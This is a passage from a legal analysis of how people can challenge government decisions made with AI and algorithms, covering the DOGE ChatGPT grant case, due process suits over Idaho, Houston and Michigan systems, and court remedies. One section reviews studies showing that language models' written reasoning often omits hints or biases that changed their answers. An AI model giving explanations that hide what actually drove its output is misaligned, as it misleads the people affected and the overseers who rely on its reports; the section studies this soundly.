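The December order may be more useful to other plaintiffs than the final judgment, because the order treats AI output that influenced a decision as part of the record. But it is one district judge's ruling, and the plaintiffs in that case could point to DOGE's visible role and to more than 1,400 cancellations within three days, while Pratt has only one letter.

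### What the judgment decided

McMahon based her judgment on DOGE's lack of authority over the grants and on two constitutional violations. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by penalizing views they associated with DEI and by singling out grants for their association with the Biden administration. She also found that they had violated equal protection by using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria. She had evidence of this beyond ChatGPT's wording. When lawyers asked Fox why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he answered that it was "focused on a singular race".

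The government argued that a new administration may change its funding priorities, reward merit and cut waste. It cited Justice William Rehnquist's separate opinion in *State Farm*, in which he called a change of administration a reasonable basis for an agency to reassess its programs. McMahon accepted that officials could set new priorities for future grants, but she noted that Rehnquist had added that the agency must stay within the limits set by Congress. Congress had told the endowment to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture, and DOGE had treated that quality as a reason to cancel grants. No one had compared the grants' merits, either.

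McMahon would not let the government blame ChatGPT, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

The final judgment left the APA claims undecided, so it does not hold that using ChatGPT in this way was arbitrary and capricious. Some summaries suggest that the plaintiffs also won under the APA, and the Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, announced a victory "on every count". McMahon's preliminary ruling in July 2025 may have added to the confusion, because it found that the guild's side was likely to succeed under both the First Amendment and the APA (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

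The facts would have supported that argument. DOGE asked a question with no defined standard, ignored the applications and treated two projects about veterans differently for no reason related to their quality. The government would have had trouble defending the plastics rationale under any definition of DEI. An agency that defined its terms, tested the tool and had staff read the files would be much harder to challenge on the same ground.

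### What a usable record would contain

The humanities plaintiffs could prove their case partly because Fox had kept ChatGPT's answers beside the grant descriptions. An agency that wants a court to uphold a model-driven decision should save more than that. For Pratt, a useful file would contain the following:

| Item | What the file should show | What a judge could check |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which release of the model scored Pratt, and when the agency last changed it | Whether the agency had tested that release |
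| Inputs | The records that the model compared, with their sources and dates | Whether they are accurate and about her |
| Instructions | The score that triggers a flag or, for a chatbot, the full prompt | Whether the agency asked a question that the law makes relevant |
| Output | Her score and any text the tool produced | Whether the letter gives the real reason |
| Error rates | How many flagged people turned out to be eligible, including in cases like hers | How much weight a flag deserves |
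| Human review | What the employee read, what she concluded and whether she was free to disagree | Whether anyone exercised independent judgment |

An overall accuracy figure would not be enough. Suppose the model checks one million beneficiaries, of whom 10,000 are ineligible, and classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It would flag 9,500 ineligible people and 49,500 eligible people (5 percent of 990,000). About 84 percent of the people flagged would therefore be eligible, although the vendor could truthfully call the model 95 percent accurate. The agency might still reasonably use the model to choose files for a closer look, but a flag alone would be poor evidence for stopping a benefit.

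The agency needs to save the model's output at the time of the decision. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, and companies update or withdraw them, so rerunning the prompt a year later may not reproduce what the employee saw. McMahon does not say in the opinion which version of ChatGPT Fox used.

A complete form can still be uninformative. Brandes created 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records and ran them through an automatic format check. The check caught every record that lacked a required field but none of the other faults, and it accepted a record in which the fields for the claim, the rule and the limits were present but blank. Since a false record can pass every such check, the entry "human review completed" should carry little weight unless other evidence in the file supports it, such as how long an employee spent on the review or which documents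 she opened.

Brandes also offers a practical standard for what the record should contain. A reader should be able to use only the record and the items it cites to explain the decision, see what it can and cannot support, work through it again, and challenge it. If the decision cannot be repeated because it depended on judgment, the record should include that fact. Brandes does not claim that meeting this standard would satisfy any court, but the standard fits what Pratt would need.

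### When the vendor keeps the model secret

Some models are hard to understand because they are complex, others because a company withholds the details as trade secrets. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, notes that the two problems differ in law but have a similar effect on people who want reasons. The difference matters in a lawsuit because a judge can order a company to disclose its documents, but disclosure does not make a complex model simpler.

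Officials can face criminal penalties for revealing trade secrets without legal authority. But a judge can let Pratt's lawyer and an expert examine confidential material under an order not to share it. Much of what Pratt needs should not be a trade secret, because her score, the records about her and the agency's own error figures reveal little about the vendor's code.

Pratt's best precedent is *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007). The agency had used a model of driver fatigue to justify a rule allowing truck drivers longer driving hours. The D.C. Circuit struck down parts of the rule because the agency had not disclosed the model's method in time for comment and had not explained important parts of it. Because the ruling concerned a regulation, it would help Pratt most if she could show that the fraud model worked like a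 rule.

For decisions about individuals, the agency could cite *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019). Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, had applied for disability benefits. An expert testified at his hearing that he could still do certain jobs and that hundreds of thousands of such jobs existed. She relied partly on her own surveys, which she would not hand over because they were confidential. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that her refusal did not automatically prevent the agency from relying on her testimony, and that a judge has to consider each case as a whole.

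Biestek's lawyer could at least question the expert about her methods, but Pratt cannot question a model, and the employee who used it may know only the score. Pratt could argue that a secret score with no knowledgeable witness deserves less weight than the expert's testimony did. An agency buying a model could avoid much of this dispute by insisting on the right to test it and to show its documentation to a court.

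### Whether a model's explanation is the real reason

An agency that cannot examine its model might rely on the explanation the model produces. Language models readily write explanations, and an employee could paste one into a letter. McMahon suspected that Fox's repeated question had led ChatGPT to supply rationales he seemed to want. She had no test to show this, and the "No" answers in the spreadsheet count somewhat against it. But researchers have tested whether models' explanations reflect what influenced their answers.

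*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) tested whether two models' written reasoning mentioned hints that had changed their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Claude's reasoning was also more than 40 percent longer on average when it left the hint out, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily complete.

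Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a task closer to what agencies do. They asked models to screen job applicants and changed details that suggested race or sex. When they added realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups, in favor of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, similarly found that models' hiring, loan and university admissions decisions were influenced by factors their reasoning did not mention, including how formally an applicant wrote.

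Other results are more encouraging. In an earlier study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models contradicted themselves by arguing for the same answer to both. GPT-4o mini did this in 13 percent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04 percent when it reasoned at length. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2025 that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard for a model to do without it.

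Many of the models in these experiments are old, so the percentages do not describe the tools agencies use today. METR's reassurance also applies least to simple yes-or-no screening tasks like Fox's, because a model can answer them without working anything out in writing.

The government could object that people also give reasons that differ from their real motives, and that the law usually accepts those reasons without inquiring further. That is true, which is why *Morgan* matters. But courts trust officials partly because they take an oath and can answer for what they sign. An agency can also test a model by changing one fact in Pratt's file, such as her address, and seeing whether the score changes. Nobody can run that test on an employee who has already decided. If the agency keeps the model and Pratt's inputs, both sides can test the explanation instead of arguing about whether to believe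 it.

### Whether existing law is enough

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that agencies can use machine learning within existing law. Courts have long reviewed complicated models without asking agencies to explain every calculation. On this view, an agency can satisfy *State Farm* by stating what it wants the algorithm to predict, explaining why the data are suitable and showing that the results are reliable. It does not have to explain each of the model's internal steps.

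This is persuasive for a model that sorts applications or allocates inspectors. The humanities process would have failed even this test, since Fox had no defined goal and checked no results. The test answers less of Pratt's complaint, because evidence that a model works well on average does little to help a judge decide whether the agency confused her with someone else.

Strandburg (2019) is more doubtful in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*. Giving reasons helps a judge afterward, but it also helps the agency, because an official who has to explain a rule may notice that it makes no sense. If nobody can follow how a tool reaches its results, the agency and everyone else lose that check. According to Abiri's summary of their work, Calo and Citron add that automation can leave courts with thin records or none.

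These objections are better arguments for overturning a decision than for concluding that courts cannot review it. Under *Chenery* and *State Farm*, an agency that cannot explain its decision should lose. The judge in the humanities case understood DOGE's process well once she had the prompt and the spreadsheets, although nobody explained ChatGPT's internal workings to her. Plaintiffs face a more serious difficulty earlier in a case, when they may not know enough about the model to persuade a judge to order its disclosure.

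Caputo proposes three changes. The first would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record, documenting each AI system's purpose, versions, testing and monitoring. The dossier would give Pratt most of the system-wide information in the table above without a discovery dispute, but her own inputs and the employee's review would still have to come from her file.

The second would trigger new procedures when an update to a model effectively amends the rule the model applies. Under the third, "deference to audit", judges would defer to an agency because it had tested its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, not because of its general expertise. Caputo argues that oversight could then take fewer resources, since one evaluation can support many decisions. He is wary of adding paperwork for its own sake. Recently, changing one number in the national limit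 on fine particle pollution took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction.

The audit standard could disadvantage people the system wrongly flags. If an audit finds that 97 of every 100 flags are correct, a judge who defers to it may be less willing to listen to the other three people. An agency that both set the standards and performed the tests could also earn deference for a lenient audit. Courts could reduce the first problem by deferring only on whether the system is generally reliable, and then examining the claimant's own evidence in the usual way.

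Judges probably could not adopt these proposals by themselves. In *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court held that courts generally may not require agencies to follow procedures beyond those in the APA and other laws. Congress could require a dossier, or an agency could bind itself to keep one through a regulation. Without either, a judge can still rule that an agency's explanation is inadequate because it left out the model's error rates or the basis for a flag. To avoid losing on that ground, an agency would have to keep much of the information a dossier would contain.

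## Due process claims against automated decisions

Judges generally cannot require more procedure than Congress does unless the Constitution requires it. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". An agency that takes away something the clause protects must usually tell the person why and give her a fair chance to respond. By contrast, when an agency decides an individual case without a formal hearing, the APA on its own requires little more than a brief statement of the grounds for a denial.

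The Fourteenth Amendment places the same limit on states and cities, and the most detailed rulings on automated decisions come from suits against them.

### What the clause protects

In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university in Wisconsin declined to rehire a teacher, David Roth, when his one-year contract ended. The Supreme Court held that hoping or expecting to keep something is not enough to create a property interest in it. Roth had no property interest in a second year because no law or contract gave him "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it".

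Pratt passes this test easily. The law requires Social Security to pay everyone who qualifies, and the government accepted in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that people already receiving disability benefits have a property interest in them.

### The three factors and Pratt's letter

*Eldridge* also set the test for how much process a person is due. A judge weighs three things:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
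2. how likely the existing procedures are to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would help;
3. what the safeguard would cost the government, in money and in other ways.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court gave welfare recipients a right to a hearing before their payments stopped. It later refused the same right to Eldridge, who received disability benefits. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, and doctors' written reports settle most cases. The agency had also sent Eldridge its tentative conclusion and its reasons, and invited him to reply, before it stopped his payments.

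Pratt received no such warning, and her letter contained two words of explanation. She therefore has a much stronger claim to earlier and fuller notice than to an earlier hearing.

A model's error rate belongs under the second factor, but the rate depends on which cases one counts. In *Eldridge*, the parties offered figures ranging from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of those that claimants had appealed to a hearing. Suppose Social Security stops payments to 10,000 flagged people, of whom 1,500 are eligible. If 2,000 people appeal and 1,200 win, claimants' lawyers can cite an error rate of 60 percent and the agency can cite 12 percent. The true rate is 15 percent, because another 300 eligible people either never appealed or lost their appeals.

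On the same figures, the amount paid to ineligible people depends on the safeguard. Paying all 10,000 people for the 11 months a hearing might take would send $93.5 million to the 8,500 who are ineligible, and the agency might never recover much of it. If the agency instead described the mismatched record in its letter and waited 30 days for a reply, it would pay ineligible people about $8.5 million. Without either safeguard, the 1,500 eligible people would go without $16.5 million over those 11 months.

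To show that a bank account belongs to another woman of the same name, Pratt needs to know which account the agency attributed to her. She does not need the model's formula, which the agency could object to disclosing on the ground that it would help cheats evade the model. If she claims instead that the agency calculated her score wrongly, she needs much more information, and the agency has a stronger interest in withholding it.

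### Idaho's care budgets

*K.W. v. Armstrong* applied the three factors to software. Idaho's Medicaid program pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in their communities instead of in institutions. An assessor records each person's needs, and software uses that record to calculate an annual budget. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, then made further adjustments.

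In July 2011 Idaho changed the formula, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount but not the reason for it, according to Midpage. The complaint, posted by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), alleged cuts of up to 42 percent under a method the state itself called secret. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that the notices were inadequate because people could not prepare a response without knowing why their budgets fell.

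In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho then examined the software itself. Idaho had begun with 3,512 participants' records but could use only 733 to build the tool, because many of the rest were incomplete or plainly wrong. One listed a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little money. While the state still let employees reconsider the tool's figures, they raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed.

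Idaho argued that the average participant spent less than the tool allowed. Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics", since hundreds of people could still have inadequate budgets. The state knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. An official said lawyers had advised the state to stop testing the tool during the lawsuit.

Because so many errors were expected, the appeal process mattered more, and Winmill found it poor. To get more money, a participant had to show a risk to her "health and safety", a phrase the state had never defined. If an official turned her down at the first stage, the state did not tell her why. Nearly 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help them appeal.

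Participants also could not use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence at a hearing. Its publisher feared losing sales and said people might learn to game the test. Winmill weighed those concerns under *Eldridge* and found they did not justify the ban, because a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars and an assessor could easily add up the scores wrong. The state could protect the publisher by disclosing only the relevant pages under a confidentiality order.

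Winmill ordered the state to produce plans for sharing the booklet, defining "health and safety", finding each participant a suitable representative for appeals, and improving and regularly testing the tool. In *Partial Declaratory Judgment*, Winmill (2016) also declared a right to inspect and copy information about the budget method, except the booklet, which he had dealt with separately.

The parties settled in 2016, but the state still had not introduced a fair replacement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out court orders, to speed up the work. A ruling that a tool is unreliable may therefore do little for participants until someone builds a better one.

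### Houston's secret teacher scores

Unlike the Idaho plaintiffs, who could eventually see how the state set their budgets, teachers in Houston could not check their scores at all. From 2011 to 2015, the school district rated many of them using software from the company SAS, which compared their students' test score growth with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

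SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes promptly, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and might alter everyone else's score.

The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. The Fifth Circuit held that the controllers should have had a chance to test the samples themselves. Smith reasoned that teachers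 likewise needed a way to verify the scores that could end their careers.

The district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed, but said a public agency could not use a company's secrets as a reason to violate its employees' rights. If the agency could not disclose enough for teachers to challenge their scores, it should stop using the scores for dismissals and let the company keep its secrets.

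Smith ruled against the teachers on their other claims, in which they argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure of good teaching. He held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that work only slightly. That is hard to reconcile with Winmill's holding that the Idaho tool's unreliability itself violated due process. A federal agency would cite Smith's ruling against anyone who attacks a model's general accuracy. It is safer for a plaintiff to argue that she could not find and correct the error in her own case.

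The case never reached trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported the settlement that October. According to the AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not independently test or challenge.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Idaho or Houston by using a system called MiDAS to find people guilty of fraud without any human involvement. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, Judge Clay (2019) described the plaintiffs' account of how it worked.

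MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose she earned $5,200 in the first four weeks, lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other nine. The software would treat her as having earned $400 every week and flag her nine reports of no income as false. MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the worker's online account, which she might not have opened for years. The questionnaire did not explain the suspicion, and if she did not answer within ten days, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud.

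The penalty was four times the benefits at issue, on top of repayment, so a person who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000. According to the complaint, the state auditor reviewed more than 22,000 of these findings and found that 93 percent did not involve fraud. The plaintiffs also alleged that about half the findings were still wrong after employees began to take part.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, had to assume these allegations were true at that stage, and it let the due process claim proceed against six officials. The officials argued that no earlier case had involved such a system, but the court answered that officials cannot escape settled rules by using new technology. The court also rejected the argument that MiDAS, not the officials, had caused the harm, because the officials had run the system and enforced its findings.

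The officials had also pointed to the state's appeal process. The court replied that a later appeal alone does not satisfy due process when the loss results from an established procedure rather than an employee's unpredictable mistake. This distinction matters when an agency routinely uses a model, because the agency can foresee the errors and provide a safeguard in advance.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled against the four remaining plaintiffs after the evidence had been gathered. The state had not cut off ongoing benefits to any of them. It had sent them notices and given them a chance to appeal months or years before it took their tax refunds or wages or refused them new benefits. The court granted the last two officials qualified immunity because no earlier case had clearly held such procedures unconstitutional. It did not decide whether the notices were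 constitutional.

Other workers did better in state court. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in 2014 and intercepted his tax refund despite his protest. It later admitted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held, four to three, that people can seek damages for violations of the state constitution unless that constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or another adequate remedy exists. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test and refused damages in this case. The ruling affected about 40,000 workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state agreed in October 2022 to settle for $20 million.

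### Arkansas and the missing public notice

A lawsuit in Arkansas shows how a plaintiff can stop an algorithm without proving that it treats anyone unfairly. Nurses used to decide how many hours of home care disabled Medicaid recipients received. In 2016 the state gave the task to an algorithm, which affected about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). The plaintiffs said it cut their hours by an average of 43 percent.

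In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs and held that they did not have to finish the agency's appeals before going to court, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone. He ruled that the public notice of the new rule had not described the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

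That ruling protected everyone in the program at once, but the state could fix the problem by correcting its procedure. It soon adopted an emergency rule that let it keep the same formula. Griffen held the department in contempt, and the state supreme court overturned his decision five to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A due process ruling is harder to avoid this way, because even an agency that adopts its rule properly must give each person reasons and a fair chance to dispute them.

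### What carries over to federal agencies

The constitutional test is the same for federal and state agencies. *Eldridge* was a Social Security case, and the employer in *Banks* was a federal agency. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit required disclosure even where national security was at stake. The President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and the court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence against it and had a chance to answer.

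The rules on who may sue, and for what, differ much more:

| In the state and local cases | Against a federal agency |
|---|---|
| Section 1983 gives a right to sue officials acting under state law | The plaintiff needs the APA, a benefits statute or a direct constitutional claim |
| A court can order officials to change their procedures | Section 702 waives immunity for such orders, unless another statute limits them |
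| Michigan's constitution allows damages | The federal Constitution allows no damages against an agency |
| Winning plaintiffs can usually recover their lawyers' fees | Plaintiffs usually recover fees only if the government's position lacked substantial justification |

State and federal courts differ over damages partly because they have different powers. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts *Bauserman* with *Egbert v. Boule*, decided the same summer, and notes that state courts have common-law powers that federal courts lack.

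The difference over fees affects whether anyone can afford to bring such a case. The Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers had earned $400,234 in fees by 2016, partly for finding out how the budget tool worked.

### Whether an agency must disclose that it used AI

The Idaho and Michigan rulings concerned people's right to know the reasons for a decision, which differs from a right to know what software helped make it. If Pratt's letter had named the bank account that did not match, Social Security could argue that she had all she needed to respond. She would have a stronger argument for learning about the model if the employee had relied on the score itself, as the Houston district did, because she could not respond to the real reason without knowing the score existed.

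The May 2026 ruling on the humanities grants rested on other grounds and does not establish a right to such notice, but its facts show why notice could matter. JBizNews' *Judge Issues Scathing 143-Page Ruling Against DOGE for Using ChatGPT* describes a museum that lost a $349,000 grant to replace its heating and cooling system. If DOGE had first told the museum that ChatGPT had linked the project to diversity, the museum could have pointed out the mistake.

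In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), a case that did not involve AI, the Supreme Court found that the government had given Venezuelan detainees inadequate notice of their deportation under a wartime law. The detainees received about 24 hours' warning and no information about how to object. An agency that gives someone a model's conclusion but no practical way to contest it would risk the same criticism, though a judge would demand less when the person stands to lose money rather than liberty.

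### People with weaker claims

The Supreme Court has never decided whether first-time applicants for a benefit have a protected interest in it. Many appeals courts say they do if the law requires the agency to pay everyone who qualifies. In *American Manufacturers v. Sullivan* (1999), however, the Court held that injured workers had no property interest in payment for medical treatment until they showed that the treatment was reasonable and necessary. Medicare could cite that case against a patient who objects to an AI-assisted refusal under the WISeR trial.

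**People seeking discretionary benefits.** A person generally has no entitlement to a benefit that officials are free to refuse. The Houston opinion cited a Tennessee ruling that teachers had no property interest in bonuses. Most appeals courts take the same view of discretionary relief from deportation, and a noncitizen abroad has no constitutional right to a particular process for a first visa. But in *Ching v. Mayorkas* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that a citizen had a protected interest in his petition for his immigrant wife, because the law required the agency to approve it if the couple met the conditions. The agency had denied the petition because it believed her earlier marriage was a sham, and it had relied on a statement from her former husband. The court held that the couple should have had a chance to question him.

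Immigrants often plead due process alongside other claims, so that they still have a case if a judge finds no protected interest. The plaintiffs in *Doe v. Trump* (2026), who challenged a hold on their applications for immigration benefits, argued that the government had violated both due process and the APA.

Courts often accept a prompt human hearing after the decision, especially when the person has already had some notice. The No Fly List cases show that courts may accept even a partial summary of the evidence. The government can also argue that a score was only one factor in an official's decision. Wisconsin's highest court accepted a similar argument about a risk score a judge had considered at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Smith rejected that argument in Houston because the district's own policies made it hard to believe that a hearing officer would freely disregard a low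 score. Pratt would need similar evidence about how supervisors treat employees who disagree with a flag.

### Proving that a model discriminates

The Fifth Amendment also guarantees equal protection, but a plaintiff who relies on unequal results must usually prove that officials meant to discriminate. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., failed a written test at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this difference alone did not violate the Constitution. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court added that officials must have acted "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

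Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 6 percent of eligible Black beneficiaries and 2 percent of eligible white ones. Under *Davis* and *Feeney*, Black beneficiaries would probably lose an equal protection claim based only on those figures, even if officials knew about the disparity. Their case would be much stronger if the agency had chosen race as an input, or had chosen a proxy such as neighborhood to target them.

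A model's training data create a further problem. The Regulatory Review warns that commercial models learn from social media and other sources that may bring race or sex into an agency's decisions without its knowledge. It cites a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool penalized résumés containing the word "women's". An agency's ignorance of such a bias would help explain a bad result but would also make intent harder to prove.

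The Michigan plaintiffs tried to avoid having to identify a racial or other group by arguing that the state had irrationally singled them out as individuals. The Sixth Circuit rejected that claim because they had not alleged that anyone did so intentionally. The parties later dropped it, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

The humanities plaintiffs succeeded because DOGE's question to ChatGPT and its staff's testimony showed what people intended. An agency that buys a general fraud model may leave no such evidence. A plaintiff can test whether changing only a person's apparent race changes the score, which is better evidence than a gap in scores between groups, but she must still connect the bias to an official's purpose. If she cannot, she may do better arguing under the APA that the agency knew about the gap and failed to consider it.

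## What a court can order

Even if Pratt proves that Social Security acted unlawfully, the judge's order may correct only her file. Other orders can stop an agency from using a model or reopen decisions about other people. Section 706(2) of the APA directs judges to "set aside" unlawful agency action (vacatur). Section 706(1) lets them compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, and section 705 lets them suspend an agency action while a case continues. Judges can also issue declarations and injunctions.

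| Order | Does it stop the tool? | Does it reopen past decisions? | Does it correct one person's file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Not directly, though agencies usually comply | No | Only if the agency acts on it |
| Injunction | Yes, if the judge bars its use | Only if the judge orders that too | Yes, if the judge orders it |
| Stay under section 705 | For now, if it suspends the policy of using the tool | No | It can suspend a decision temporarily |
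| Vacatur of a policy | Yes, if staff need that policy to use the tool | Not automatically | Not by itself |
| Vacatur of one decision | No | Only that decision | Usually, though the agency may decide again |
| Order to act under section 706(1) | No | No | It produces a decision, which may be unfavorable |
| Remand without vacatur | No | No | Only if the agency changes its mind |

Pratt would sue under the Social Security Act, so she would probably need to represent a class to get an order about the model itself.

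### What each final order does

Although a declaration does not command anyone, Judge Justin Walker noted in the D.C. Circuit's *Make the Road New York v. Mullin* (2026) that it can have much the same effect as a command, because the winner can return to court for an injunction to enforce it. An appeals court can suspend a declaration. In February 2026 a Massachusetts judge declared that Homeland Security's policy on deporting people to countries other than their own was unlawful, but the First Circuit put the ruling on hold the next month, according to Law360's *1st Circuit Stays Order Largely Barring 3rd-Country Removal Of Noncitizen Class* (2026).

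A judge can punish officials for contempt if they disobey an injunction. McMahon permanently barred the government from giving any effect to the mass termination of humanities grants, and the endowment has begun to restore them. The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) that judges should not add an injunction when vacatur would be enough. A plaintiff who wants both could argue that staff would keep following a model's flags informally after vacatur.

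Vacatur removes an action's legal effect. If a court vacated an instruction to stop payment on every flagged file, staff could no longer rely on it, but the agency could still use the software to choose files for review. People who had already lost benefits would usually need to appeal or ask the agency to reopen their cases. The mentally ill claimants in *City of New York* did better because the judge ordered Social Security to reopen their cases.

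A 2026 ruling on visas could help people challenge an instruction that officials follow a model. The State Department had told consular officers to refuse immigrant visas to nationals of 75 countries, even if an officer had individually assessed an applicant and found her eligible. A federal court in New York struck down the policy, according to the law firm Fredrikson. An instruction to refuse everyone a model flags would similarly override individual assessments.

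A court that orders an agency to act under section 706(1) usually sets a deadline but doesn't dictate the result. In *Sangster v. Rubio*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, an adoptive mother and her daughter asked a judge to make the State Department decide the visa applications of the daughter and her sister. Someone whose appeal is delayed because a model flagged it for extra checks could ask for the same kind of order. She would have to show that the delay was unreasonable, and even if she got the order, the agency could still deny her appeal.

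A judge who finds a mistake may also send a decision back but leave it in force while the agency fixes it. Under *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit considers how serious the mistake is and how much disruption setting the decision aside would cause. An agency would argue that improper payments would resume if it switched off a fraud model, and a plaintiff could answer that employees can review files without it. Some judges object to this remedy altogether, because the APA says courts "shall" set aside unlawful action.

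### Suspending a policy before the final decision

Interim relief matters because a model can affect thousands of people before a judge reaches a final decision. The judge considers the same four things for a preliminary injunction and a section 705 stay: whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether she will suffer irreparable harm without the order, how the order would affect each side, and the public interest.

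Plaintiffs often struggle to show irreparable harm. The full Fourth Circuit vacated the order restricting DOGE's access to Social Security records because the plaintiffs did not face such harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). Courts usually treat lost money as reparable, so Pratt would again rely on her eviction.

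A recent request succeeded in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners he considered responsible for censoring Americans. That December, the State Department told consular officers to check whether H-1B visa applicants had worked in fact-checking or content moderation. It also acted against five people, including the leaders of two of the coalition's member organizations. The coalition, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued on March 9, 2026.

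Judge James Boasberg stayed the policy on July 14. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment by penalizing a viewpoint, and that fear of it was already keeping members from speaking and working together. The government objected that the coalition had waited too long after the May announcement. Boasberg replied that the threat had become much clearer in December, when officials began enforcing the policy against named people. Someone challenging an AI policy could make the same argument if an agency announced a model long before acting on its results.

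The coalition did not have to post a bond, because the bond requirement applies to injunctions and not to section 705 stays. Boasberg refused to limit the stay to the coalition's members, so it covers every visa applicant and visa holder who works or has worked in the relevant fields, according to the law firm Fragomen. But the government can still deny visas on other grounds, and the State Department's wider review of applicants' social media continues. A stay of one policy that relies on a model may likewise let the agency keep using the model for other purposes.

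Boasberg relied on *Make the Road*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided three weeks earlier. Homeland Security had expanded expedited removal, a fast deportation process without a hearing before an immigration judge, to people throughout the country. A district judge stayed the expansion in August 2025. On appeal, two of the three judges agreed that section 705 gave her that power. They called a stay "the preliminary form of vacatur". A stay suspends a policy instead of commanding officials, so they held that the bar on class-wide immigration injunctions did not apply.

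A different pair of judges on the same panel found that the plaintiffs would probably lose their due process claim, so the court vacated the stay. The expansion took effect on July 17, according to AILA's *D.C. Circuit Allows Expansion of Expedited Removal* (2026). Ten days later, the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case. Unless that court or the Supreme Court rules otherwise, people who sue in Washington over an AI model used in immigration can ask for a stay even where they could not get a class-wide injunction.

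### Who benefits after Trump v. CASA

Before June 2025, a judge could often block a federal policy for everyone even if only a few people had sued. Several judges blocked President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship this way. In *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts in 1789. An injunction should go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief, although it may also benefit other people if no narrower order would protect the plaintiffs.

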